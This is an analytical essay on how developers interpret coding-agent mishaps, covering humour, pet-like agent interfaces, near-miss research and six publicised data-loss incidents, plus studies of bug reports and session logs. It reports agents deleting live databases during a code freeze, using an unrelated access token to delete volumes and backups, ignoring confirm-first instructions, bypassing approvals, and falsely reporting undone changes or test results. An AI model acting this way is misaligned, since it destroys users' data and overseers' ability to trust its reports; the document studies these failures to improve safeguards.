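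The evidence for this reply is only indirect. Ashktorab and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people found robots more likeable when they apologised, and more capable when they also offered a plan to fix the error. Explanations that accepted fault preserved trust better than those that shifted blame. These studies measured people's opinions, and none measured how quickly anyone recovered lost work.

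An agent can promptly admit a mistake without talking about panic, by naming the command it ran, the folder it deleted and the safest next step. Accuracy matters more than tone, and a fluent confession may not be accurate. Navneet and Chandra note that the Replit agent also reportedly produced false test results, and they call for logs that people can audit for truthfulness. A developer would be wise to use the confession to decide where to look in the log, and to rely on the log for what happened.

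### From trust to perceived risk

Experiments on human-like machines also offer evidence about how risky people think a system is, and they often find that human-like features increase trust. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a paper on AI translation, describes two examples. Waytz and colleagues found that people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had human-like features, and Natarajan and Gombolay found that human-likeness was one of the strongest predictors of whether people trusted and complied with a robot. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of AI personality, concludes that human-likeness increases trust but also encourages misplaced trust. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people may overestimate what AI systems can do, though it describes the link between human-likeness and trust as "not straightforward".

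In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) tested how trust relates to perceived risk. They had 1,256 people use an online financial adviser with various human-like designs and asked how risky it would be to follow its advice. They distinguished cognitive trust, which is confidence in the adviser's competence, from affective trust, which comes from warmth and emotional connection. People who found the adviser more human-like trusted it more in both ways, and those with more trust saw less risk.

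A more human-like adviser was associated with greater cognitive trust, and therefore lower perceived risk, among people with little financial knowledge, but with higher perceived risk among people who knew a lot about finance.

Developers may not belong in the second group, because someone can know a programming language well and still not know which folders an agent can delete. A feeling of control could also work against the effect of expertise. Reani and colleagues describe a study by Kim and McGill in which human-like features on gambling machines made people who felt powerful see less risk and people who felt powerless see more. A developer giving orders to an agent may feel both expert and powerful.

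Reani and colleagues' main predictor was how human-like each participant found the adviser. Researchers can influence that perception but can't assign it at random. Two people may disagree about how human-like the same adviser is, and people who are generally more trusting may find it more human-like. The link with perceived risk could therefore partly reflect differences between participants.

It is also unclear whether findings about human-like advisers apply to pet-like agents. Reani and colleagues cite evidence that an informal style can make an adviser seem friendly but less competent, and that people see more risk in advisers they consider less competent. A cartoon creature might likewise lead developers to like the agent more but check its work more carefully.

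### Pets built into coding tools

Vendors have already combined pet-like framing with the controls developers use to supervise agents. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records that Claude Code's April 1, 2026 release added a `/buddy` command, with an invitation to "hatch a small creature that watches you code". According to CNX Software's *Anthropic’s open-source Claude Desktop Buddy* (2026), the command began as an April Fools' joke and was meant to make long sessions less boring. The creature's mood changed with the developer's coding activity.

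By late April, Anthropic had also published an open-source project for a physical desk pet that connects to the Claude desktop app by Bluetooth and runs on a device costing about $30. The pet displays permission prompts, which the developer can approve or deny with its buttons without returning to the app. CNX Software presents this as a solution to frequent approvals. The pet's animations show it asleep when disconnected, sweating while the agent works and on alert when a prompt is waiting. If the developer approves a prompt in under five seconds, the pet displays floating hearts.

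None of the seven animations that CNX Software lists rewards a refusal. Five seconds may be enough to approve a harmless request to list some files, but it is a short time to check the path in an `rm` command. The hearts therefore reward speed at a step meant to make the developer look before the agent acts, which could worsen approval fatigue. But the buttons make prompts less disruptive, so some developers who would otherwise have switched to auto-approval may keep the prompts on. No known study has measured either effect.

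Other companies have made similar companions. Espressif's *Building an OpenCode Companion with ESP-BLE-UART and ESP-VoCat* (2026), a tutorial from a chip maker, shows how to turn a small device with a round screen into a desktop pet for the coding agent OpenCode. The pet also displays permission requests and lets the user approve or reject them with a button.

OpenAI's *Codex app settings* describes pets as optional animated companions that float over other applications and show whether Codex is running, waiting for input or ready for review. Engadget's *OpenAI introduces AI-generated pets for its Codex app* reports that users can choose from eight built-in pets or generate their own. In a post shared by OpenAI's developer account, Kath Korevec, who worked on the feature, wrote that pets add "a little more whimsy" but are also useful because they give more information about what Codex is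 doing. Such a pet might improve supervision by helping a developer notice sooner that work is ready for review.

The Codex app also lets users choose a "Friendly" or "Pragmatic" personality for the agent, or "None", which removes the personality instructions. Developers who share Navneet and Chandra's concern can therefore turn off some of the human-like cues.

Researchers could use these products to study whether endearing agents lead people to leave safeguards off, which the experiments on customers did not measure. They could give some developers a pet and others a plain status light with the same buttons, then slip a few harmful commands into the permission prompts. If the developers with pets approved more of those commands or turned on auto-approval more often, that would be direct evidence that cuteness weakens supervision.

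## Studies of learning from near misses and other people's failures

The experiments on humour and on endearing machines leave out how a mishap ends. When an agent deletes a database and someone restores it an hour later, developers who hear about it learn both that such a deletion can happen and that this one turned out fine. Safety researchers call this a near miss, an event that could have caused serious loss but didn't, because of luck or a late rescue. In experiments on hurricanes, space missions and oil drilling, people often took more risks after a near miss, and their reaction depended on how they interpreted it.

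### Why a lucky escape looks like a success

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss in which chance prevented failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and the failed manager lower than both. A software team that thinks this way would judge a developer whose agent deleted a live table, which luckily could be restored, much like one whose agent had never deleted anything, and would see little reason to check the agent's permissions.

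A second set of experiments tested how information about near misses affects people's choices. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone data about failures but left out a paragraph about near misses for one group. Across these experiments, people who had near-miss information tended to choose a riskier option than people who did not.

Dillon and Tinsley distinguish statistical risk, which people calculate from probabilities, from the risk people feel. They argue that a near miss lowers felt risk without necessarily changing statistical risk. A later study, *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), supports this. It found that people were less likely to buy flood insurance for a house that had escaped damage in an earlier hurricane. The researchers had told them the probabilities, and concluded that people "simply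 felt differently" about those numbers (quoted in Sundali, Safford and Croson, 2012, *The impact of near-miss events on betting behavior*).

Researchers disagree about what changes after a near miss. Dillon argues in *Close encounters* that people come to see the consequences as less dangerous but don't change their estimate of the likelihood. Sundali and colleagues think people act as if the event had become less likely. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, points to base-rate neglect, in which people give too much weight to the details of one case and too little to how often such things happen. The right remedy depends on who is correct. If a recovered database makes deletion seem less harmful, a warning should spell out what the company would have lost. If developers give too much weight to the details of one story, they need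 the general rate, which they rarely have.

Near misses outside the laboratory don't always make people careless. Dillon describes a study by Dow and Cutter of South Carolina residents who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, only for it to miss the state. The miss played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. However, those residents had taken a precaution before their near miss, while a developer who recovers a database by luck may not have taken any.

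### "It held" and "it almost failed"

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took fewer precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. It held among people with different levels of real expertise, so developers can't assume that technical knowledge protects them.

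Dillon calls the first reading, that the system held, resilient, and the second, that it almost failed, vulnerable. In Schneier (2015), *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, a reader gave an example from network security. A team asking for money could report 10,000 probes of its network and no breach, or 10,000 probes by people who will eventually find a weakness.

The vulnerable reading may do less good than this contrast suggests. According to the risk communication specialist Sandman (2014), people who hear about a vulnerable near miss take precautions about as often as people who hear about no near miss at all. The vulnerable reading avoids the harm done by the reassuring one, but it doesn't make people more careful. Sandman makes an exception for very vivid and frightening events, such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which the public saw as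 a disaster even though little radiation escaped.

Suppose an agent deletes a company's customer database during a routine clean-up, and the only surviving copy is on the laptop of a colleague who forgot to delete it. If a funny account ends with the agent's grovelling apology and everyone back at work by lunchtime, readers may conclude that the system worked. It would be at least as funny to end with the company surviving only because a colleague forgot to delete a file, and that ending would make clear that the company had no working backup.

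A joke can therefore support either reading, but recovery stories probably favor the reassuring one. Under benign violation theory, a happy ending makes the deletion seem benign and so easier to laugh at, but it also makes the database look safer than it was.

If the team had restored the database from a scheduled backup that it tested every month, it would have been right to conclude that the safeguard held. Even then, the team would have learned that the agent could delete live data, and that it should check whether the agent could delete the backup too.

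Online discussions bring both readings together. Dillon suggests further research on which reading would win when people who have had resilient near misses share their experiences with people who have had vulnerable ones. A Reddit thread about a recovered database is a natural place to study this, because some commenters will praise the backup while others ask why the agent had access.

### What 300 sessions without a loss can show

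Participants in the hurricane experiments knew the probabilities, so an earlier escape gave them no good reason to feel safer. Developers usually don't know how often agents destroy data, so for them a long run without trouble is evidence that it happens rarely. Sandman similarly argues that in workplaces, someone who doesn't know how often a behaviour ends in an accident can rationally treat each escape as a sign that it rarely does. The mistake is overestimating how strong this evidence is.

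Suppose a developer has run an agent for 300 sessions and never lost data. Let *p* be the chance of a loss in one session, and assume that sessions are independent and alike. The chance of getting through all 300 without a loss is then (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run this clean would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

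A common shortcut for estimating the highest loss rate that a clean record can't rule out with 95% confidence is to divide 3 by the number of sessions. Here that gives 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, the developer should expect about ten losses over the next 1,000 sessions.

The true rate may be much lower than the bound. If it were 0.1%, a developer would have a 74% chance of getting through 300 sessions without a loss, and would then expect one loss in the next 1,000 sessions. The developer would need about 3,000 sessions without a loss to bring the upper bound down to 0.1%.

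The same arithmetic shows why honest developers can disagree about the danger. Suppose 1,000 developers have identical set-ups and a 0.1% chance of data loss per session. After 300 sessions each, about 740 will have lost nothing and about 260 will have lost data at least once. Only chance separates the two groups, but those who lost nothing may credit their own good practice and laugh at the others.

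Both assumptions can fail. Sessions stop being alike if a developer who has gained confidence gives the agent harder tasks or turns on auto-approval, since the early sessions then reveal little about the later ones. A model update can have the same effect. Sessions stop being independent if a wrong folder path in a shared script causes the same deletion repeatedly. Losses then come in clusters, and a clean run may only mean that the developer hasn't yet used that script.

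The result also depends on what the developer counts. Ribbonfarm's *Should You Count Near-Misses as Successes or Failures?* (2012) quotes Dillon's summary of the usual attitude to a near miss: "It worked, so let's do it again". Suppose the agent deleted live data in two of the 300 sessions and the developer recovered it by luck. Counting only permanent losses gives zero, and the upper bound stays at 1%. Counting deletions gives a rate of about 0.7%. At that rate, the developer could expect about seven deletions in the next 1,000 sessions, with an upper bound of about 21, and would need luck to recover the data each time.

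### Normalisation of deviance

A group that keeps treating near misses as successes may gradually change its standards. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the 1986 launch that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger and killed its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Engineers first saw the erosion as an anomaly. But as they assessed it and the shuttles kept returning safely, they came to treat some erosion as normal and used that as the baseline for judging the next flight. Each step seemed reasonable to the people taking it, so no single decision stood out as wrong.

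In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger uses the term for a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes under the same title, Rehberger argues that organisations relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time", then mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Both writers are particularly concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads, but the reasoning also applies to accidental deletions.

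Rehberger argues mainly by analogy. The near-miss experiments make the analogy more plausible by showing that people take more risks after a lucky outcome. Some accounts of coding agents also fit it. In one, a team turned off command approvals and its agents then deleted tables that happened to be temporary. But those developers turned off the approvals because the interruptions slowed them down, and they may never have thought reading every prompt was a standard worth keeping. Vaughan traced several years of decisions in which engineers saw a specific warning sign and accepted it. To show the same thing among developers, researchers would have to follow a team for months to see whether it notices its agent exceeding instructions, decides that this is tolerable and eventually stops mentioning it.

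At the last of these stages, a running joke such as "It's done it again" could lead a team to accept unauthorised deletions as normal behaviour for the agent. It could also keep people talking about a warning sign they would otherwise ignore. No known research on coding agents has tested either possibility.

Evidence from NASA suggests that managers can influence whether people notice near misses. A study co-authored by Peter Madsen, a business professor, and described in Design World found that the agency recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety relative to goals such as efficiency, and when a project's significance was clear. The manager of a software team could apply this when an agent deletes something and people find it funny, by asking what else the agent could have reached.

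### Lessons from other people's security incidents

Most developers who hear about a deletion did not experience it themselves. In *Stories as Informal Lessons About Security*, Rader, Wash and Brooks (2012) surveyed 301 students and found that most had learned lessons about computer security from stories told informally by family and friends. The stories affected how the students thought about security and what they did later. Many students also retold the stories, so a single story could influence several people.

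In *Replication*, Pfeffer, Mai and colleagues repeated the survey with 299 people from a wider range of ages and educational backgrounds. They confirmed many of the original findings, including that people are more likely to learn from and pass on some kinds of story than others. But they also reported that younger and more educated people were less likely to change their thinking after hearing a story. Developers are often both, so stories may influence them less than they influence the general public.

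These surveys are good evidence that people believe they learn from stories, but weaker evidence of how often they do. People are more likely to remember a story that taught them something than one that didn't. They may also credit a story for a change they would have made anyway.

An experiment can avoid some of these problems. *Do Stories Help People Adopt Two-factor Authentication* (Fennell and Wash, 2019) reports three studies that used different types of story to encourage people to turn on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. Overall, the stories made people willing to adopt it, but Fennell and Wash could not work out why. Without knowing which feature of the stories matters, nobody can tell whether a joke about a deleted folder has it too. It is also easier to make people willing to act than to get them to act, as the humour experiments showed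 when their results differed between intentions and behaviour.

Research suggests that a real loss prompts safer behaviour more strongly than a near miss does. Rosoff, Cui and John (2013), in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, asked people to choose between safer and riskier responses to security problems. A previous near miss led to safer choices when the options were framed as gains. In a second experiment, with every outcome framed as a loss, people who recalled a real loss made safer choices than those who recalled a near miss. A developer who reads a funny story about an agent's mishap has had neither experience and probably has even less reason to act.

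Personal experience may not change behaviour for long either. Companies sometimes send employees fake phishing emails so that anyone who clicks learns from the mistake without suffering an attack. Earlier studies found that these drills made people less likely to click on unsafe links or give away their passwords. Gonzalez-Jimenez, Capozza and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment on the drills with 670 small and medium-sized firms and their 33,000 employees, and found only an inconsistent and short-lived effect.

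This result matters more for some safeguards than for others. Spotting phishing emails and reading every permission prompt take continual attention, so an effect that fades within weeks is of little use. But a developer can set up a sandbox or schedule automatic backups in an afternoon, so a story that causes a brief scare could have a lasting benefit if it reaches them when they have time to do so.

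### How people react to errors they have seen

Watching an AI system fail might teach more than hearing about it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, to test how an AI tool's errors affect people's willingness to use it. They showed 577 adults in the United States ten attempts by the tool to produce a diagram from someone else's instructions. Participants saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned 50 cents.

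People who had seen more errors bid less, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If they had expected the success rates they saw to continue and had cared only about the average payoff, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a fall of 20 cents instead of 6. But participants wrote their own instructions for the new diagrams, so they may reasonably have expected a different success rate.

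Anthis and colleagues predicted that errors on easy tasks would put people off more because they are more surprising. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Many jokes about agents depend on such surprise, as when a system that can write a complex program mistakes a home folder for a temporary one. The experiment gives no strong reason to think that these absurd errors make people more wary than ordinary ones. A possible exception came from an exploratory analysis of people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, in which those who had seen five easy errors bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. Most developers probably follow AI too closely to belong to that group.

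Participants in the experiment also had different information and options from developers who hear a story about a deletion. They saw a summary with the percentage of errors, whereas a series of jokes doesn't reveal how many sessions went well. A failed diagram damaged nothing and lost them only the fee for using the tool, which was always under 50 cents. They could rely on the tool less, but they couldn't make it safer. A developer who loses confidence in an agent can keep using it just as often but put it in a sandbox, and bids can't measure that choice.

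### When a story teaches a rule

A listener can learn a rule from a story only if the story includes a condition to check and something to change. "The agent deleted my home folder and said sorry" includes neither. A developer can learn from it only that agents can delete home folders, which may be news to a beginner but doesn't show an experienced user what to do differently.

The storyteller could add that the script left the folder's name blank, so the delete command pointed at the whole home folder, and that the agent could write anywhere on the disk because the sandbox was off. Listeners could then check whether their own sandbox is on and make their scripts stop when a name is blank. The story may be just as funny, but it would now apply to people who have never met the victim and don't consider themselves foolish.

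Sandman advises anyone who tells a near miss as a warning to convince the audience that the behaviour leads to real accidents often enough to matter, and to stress how close the accident came and how much luck was involved. Storytellers can usually convey the closeness and luck, for example by saying that the surviving copy of the data was on a forgotten laptop. Convincing the audience that accidents are frequent enough to matter is difficult for coding agents, because nobody has reliable figures for how often they cause losses under a given set-up.

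Some rules don't depend on those figures. If an agent's credentials allow it to delete both a database and its backups, one bad command can destroy both, however rare such commands are. A developer can confirm the problem by checking the permissions, without waiting for another near miss.

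## Case reports: how agent mishaps were told, set against records of agent failures

Developers can act on a story about lost data if the teller names something they can check in their own set-up. Accounts of six well-known mishaps from 2025 and 2026 vary widely in how much they give developers to check. Most of the evidence comes from people who lost data and posted about it on X or Reddit before journalists picked up the story, and few outsiders have checked the losses. Two larger collections, one of bug reports and one of session logs, help show which failures become famous and which ones developers simply tolerate.

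### Six mishaps and the people who told them

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app by chatting with an agent on the coding platform Replit. He nicknamed the agent "Replie" and posted enthusiastically about the experience. The agent then deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) cites the event as an example of an agent running unauthorised commands during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software.

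Lemkin published the agent's replies, which included a claim that it had panicked and a damage rating of 95 out of 100. He restored the database despite a reply that this was impossible. Although fond of "Replie", he complained publicly that Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and promised to keep development databases separate from live ones. In this case, at least, a pet-like nickname and a ridiculous confession did not prevent a specific safeguard. But Lemkin had a large following and the vendor's attention, which most people who lose files lack.

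Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, told a much less comic story in April 2026. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude, hit a credentials problem during a routine task. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the cloud host Railway. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place, so a single command deleted both within seconds.

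The agent's confession listed the rules it had broken and was as quotable as any, but Crane rejected the "oops" version, in which a clumsy model makes a mistake and apologizes. He blamed Cursor's system because its advertised guardrails had not stopped the command, and Railway's because the token could delete anything and the deletion needed no confirmation. Another Railway customer could act on this account the same day by checking what each token allows and where the backups are. Crane also had a reason to blame the vendors, since his own company had left the token where the agent could read it and had no recent copy of the data elsewhere. Railway later recovered the database.

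Reports that an agent deleted a Meta safety researcher's email are broadly true but slightly exaggerated. They are based on posts and screenshots that Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, published in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, and had told it to confirm with her before acting. It started deleting messages in bulk anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. By the time she stopped it there, it had deleted part of the inbox.

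People enjoyed the irony of Yue's job title, and she joined in by calling the mishap a rookie mistake. She also explained that the assistant had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that the software compressed the conversation to save space and dropped her instruction. That could happen to anyone who relies on an instruction in a long conversation, however experienced they are, so her self-mockery presented a systematic risk as a personal lapse.

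In the "Sorry, typo" case of August 2026, a developer asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was using a Unix-style command line on Windows, where the folder normally written as `C:\Users\` appears as `/c/Users/`. It mistook the developer's profile folder for a backup it had put in the wrong place and ran `rm -rf` on it. The developer, who called it "simultaneously the funniest and most painful AI moment I've had", wrote that the agent had wiped the entire drive, although the command pointed at the profile folder. Tom's Hardware concluded that nobody should give such tools unfettered access, which is sound advice but doesn't identify the setting to change.

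In November 2026, William Baude, a University of Chicago law professor who is not a software practitioner, asked Claude to update the page numbers in his teaching materials and went to lunch. Claude deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox and shared the story as a public service announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes the agent in its headline as admitting that it had deleted the files "through my own carelessness".

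| Case | Who told it | Loss | What was funny | Who got the blame | Safeguard named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Jason Lemkin, the user | Live database, later restored | The agent "panicked" and scored its own damage | Agent and platform | Separate development and live databases |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Summer Yue, the user | Part of an inbox | A safety researcher running to stop her own agent | Herself | Confirmation before acting, which failed |
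| PocketOS, April 2026 | Jer Crane, the founder | Live database and backups, later recovered | The agent's list of rules it had broken | Cursor and Railway | Limited tokens, confirmation of deletions, separate backups |
| "Sorry, typo", August 2026 | A Reddit user | A whole user profile | The reply | The agent | Less access for agents |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | A developer on Reddit | 48,218 live files, by the developer's count | The agent's blunt message | The developer | Git with a remote copy |
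| Syllabus, November 2026 | William Baude, the user | A year of notes and a syllabus, later recovered | The tiny task and the grovelling apology | The agent | None in particular; Dropbox saved the files |

These six cases are here because many people heard about them, so the table can't show how often agents delete data or how often they apologise for it. Suppose half of all deletions end with a quotable apology, and one in 50 of those deletions becomes famous, compared with one in 1,000 of the rest. About 95% of famous deletions would then include an apology. The table can still show that people have told the same sort of event in quite different ways and blamed different people for it.

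### The 48,000 files

The developer in the September 2026 case, whom the agent addressed as Craig, was working on software that analyses historical stock options data. According to InternetUA, he had asked Claude Code to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The agent completed ten repair tasks without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", a test copy of the project.

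Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, explains the failure using the developer's own analysis. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one that would delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions pointing to other folders. The script followed them and deleted the working files in those folders instead of removing the junctions themselves. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer counted the remaining 48,218 as live files. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

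The script had already finished when the agent told Craig to stop and read, so stopping could not save any files. His Reddit post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days. The report that everyone laughed and blamed him came from a summarising bot, which may have left out a good deal of disagreement. According to InternetUA, users also advised Craig to use Git and push his work regularly to a remote repository such as GitHub. Some suggested file-recovery programs, or the shadow copies that Windows can keep of earlier versions.

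Practical advice still appeared alongside the jokes. This counts against the simplest form of the worry about trivialisation, that a joke ends the discussion, but nobody knows whether any readers changed their own set-ups.

The advice was also easy to misremember. Craig already used Git, but the script also damaged the hidden folder that holds the project's history. Git's index, which lists the project's files, survived, but their stored contents did not, so Git could show thousands of file names but could not restore the files. Craig admitted that he lacked a current copy in a remote repository. Someone who remembers only that Craig should have used Git could wrongly feel safe with just a local repository.

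Blaming Craig's habits also left out a limitation of the product. Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a system for running Linux inside Windows. Even careful developers lack that protection if they run the agent directly on Windows. The sandbox would have saved the files only if they lay outside the folder where the agent was allowed to write. Antipov recommends keeping a separate backup and checking deletion commands before they run. The junctions are also a reason to check whether clean-up scripts follow links, since a script that does can delete files far from the folder it is supposed to clean.

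The loss therefore has three compatible explanations: the agent wrote a faulty script, Craig had no current backup, and the sandbox wasn't available on his system as it stood. The popular version presented the script as the joke and the missing backup as the lesson, and left out the sandbox.

Developers can blame the user and still be informative. In December 2025, the Hacker News user tamnd shared a Reddit story under the title *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*. One commenter wrote that Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting, which turns off permission prompts, "does exactly what it says". The commenter recommended using it only in a sandbox with no important data, and giving each agent just enough access to do its job. The commenter showed little sympathy, but readers can check within a minute whether the setting is on.

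A careful account can also have a jokey title. The title of spikelab's blog post, *claude code ate my repo*, makes the agent sound like a badly behaved dog. In the post, spikelab describes several hooks, small programs that run automatically at set moments, and says each worked as designed. Git's index had become corrupted. One hook added a file that Claude had just edited, which created a new index containing only that file. Another hook then committed the change, and Git recorded the 875 files missing from the new index as deletions. A third program, which writes commit messages, generated an accurate message for this commit. A developer who reads only the title will blame Claude. Reading the post might lead them to add a check that stops automatic commits when hundreds of files disappear at once.

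### How retelling can enlarge or shrink a risk

In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk framework to explain why some minor accidents cause great public alarm while much deadlier hazards draw little attention. They treated news of an event as a signal that passes through "stations", such as journalists, public agencies, groups of friends and individual readers. At each station people choose what to pass on and what to connect it with. Their choices can make the risk seem larger (amplification) or smaller (attenuation). People then act on that impression, and the consequences can reach far beyond those involved in the original event.

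Coverage of the 48,000 files shows both processes. TechRadar's "terrifying warning" of September 25 linked the deletion to recent discussion of agents hacking other companies' websites. Fadilpašić's FAFO version followed two days later. InternetUA's article of September 29, which drew on TechRadar's reporting, opened with warnings that uncontrolled AI could lead to human extinction. Antipov's article, published on September 26, kept to scripts, junctions and backups. By then Craig's original post had disappeared, so most later readers had only other people's versions.

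As a story about an agent mishap spreads, its risk can seem less relevant to readers' own work, and that relevance is what matters most for safeguards. The FAFO version brought the deletion to more people but presented it as something that had happened to someone who deserved it. The reference to extinction made the danger sound enormous, but also remote from whether a reader's own clean-up script follows junctions.

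English, Russian and Chinese outlets covered Baude's story within days. Tom's Hardware published it on November 6. *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude* (Карпенко, 2026), published on the Russian news site Vesti on November 8, quoted Baude's post in translation and noted that he had recovered the files. The article then moved on to a hacking story, a report that Claude had gained access to voter data in the US state of Georgia. A day later, Sina published *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), a Chinese version credited to the technology site IT Home.

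None of these headlines mentions the recovery, although Tom's Hardware reported it directly below its headline. Someone who reads only the headline would mistake a near miss for a total loss. That may exaggerate the harm, but it also prevents the complacency that near misses can cause. However, that reader also misses the useful lesson about backups, since Baude got his notes back from a service that kept copies outside the agent's control.

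Critics of the framework have objected that "amplification" implies a true signal that people then distort. The objection is strong here because the true rate of such losses is unknown. Two accounts of the 48,000 files suggest opposite conclusions, but researchers can't tell which is further from the truth without records of failures that nobody chose for their entertainment value.

### What developers report as bugs

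Al Hasan and Biswas looked for records of agent failures in GitHub issue trackers, the public pages where users report software problems. They collected 16,586 issues from 13 repositories connected with AI models, including Claude Code. Three language models screened the issues for safety failures by vote, which cut the number to 789. Human annotators then removed set-up errors, ordinary bugs without wider effects, and feature requests written up as safety concerns. This left 547 failures that happened during normal use, without an attacker.

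An issue could belong to more than one category. The most common category was constraint violations, in which the agent ignored an explicit instruction (221 issues, or 40.4%). Destructive operations, such as deleting files without permission, accounted for 134 issues (24.5%), and authorisation bypasses, in which an agent got round an access limit or acted without the required approval, accounted for 100 (18.3%). In one case, a developer told Claude to add new code without modifying any existing code. Claude changed a configuration file anyway, the system failed to start, and Claude said it had undone the change when it hadn't.

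Al Hasan and Biswas rated 176 of these failures as high in severity and 150 as critical, together nearly 60% of the total. Data loss featured in 170 issues. More than 65% of the failures arose when developers had asked an agent to fix a bug or to set up and configure something. Both are everyday jobs that require an agent to change files, so developers can't avoid the danger by sticking to routine work.

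The 60% figure is the share of severe failures among those reported publicly, and it can't be applied to all agent failures, because people rarely file a public report when an agent misunderstands them and they correct it a minute later. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that issue trackers favour visible, severe failures, and that a sample containing only failures can't show how likely one is in a given task. Their public sample also probably under-represents companies that deal with incidents internally.

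People who file issues can also be wrong about the cause. One developer reported that Claude Code was resetting a code repository every ten minutes and destroying unsaved work. The actual cause was a tool the developer had built and left running. Human annotators can remove reports that are obviously about something else, but they usually can't see what was running on a developer's computer.

Al Hasan and Biswas examined 15 issues in more depth to see whether the fault lay with the model or with the scaffolding, the software that gives the model its tools and permissions. They attributed nine to the model and six to the scaffolding. Even if these 15 were a random sample, the share due to scaffolding could be anywhere from about a fifth to almost two-thirds. The selection of repositories may also have inflated the model's share, because the researchers had dropped six agent frameworks whose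 trackers contained mostly tool-level and usage problems. Still, the result suggests that jokes about a blundering model are accurate about the cause in some cases but inaccurate in a substantial share, where a different set-up would have helped.

### What happens in ordinary sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is based on 20,574 whole working sessions from 1,639 code repositories, rather than on complaints. About 72% of the sessions came from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with agents as files, which some developers publish with their code. The rest came from developers who had opted in to public logging through the tool Entire.io.

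A language model searched each session for misalignment, which the researchers defined as a breakdown that became visible because the developer corrected the agent or objected. It identified 29,896 possible episodes. A second pass removed almost half for lack of evidence in the conversation, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

Most episodes would make poor anecdotes. A developer asks for pagination and gets infinite scrolling instead of separate pages. An agent keeps asking for confirmation after the developer has told it not to, or says that a button works when it doesn't. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. In another 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work. In another,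 an agent finalised a software release without confirmation.

Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one per 1,870 sessions. If every developer faced that rate and sessions were independent, about 85% of developers would complete 300 sessions without such an episode. This helps explain why so many find the famous deletions hard to relate to their own experience.

But 11 is probably an undercount. Tang and colleagues could include only failures that a developer reacted to in the conversation, and someone who has just lost a project may close the chat and look for recovery software. SpecStory also saves its logs inside the project folder, so an agent that deletes the whole folder may also delete the record of what it did. Developers can also decide not to publish an embarrassing session. Finally, severity was the hardest thing for the language model to label, and it agreed with the experts'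 final judgement only 64% of the time. These problems leave the exact frequency of disasters uncertain, but they don't overturn the finding that most failures are minor.

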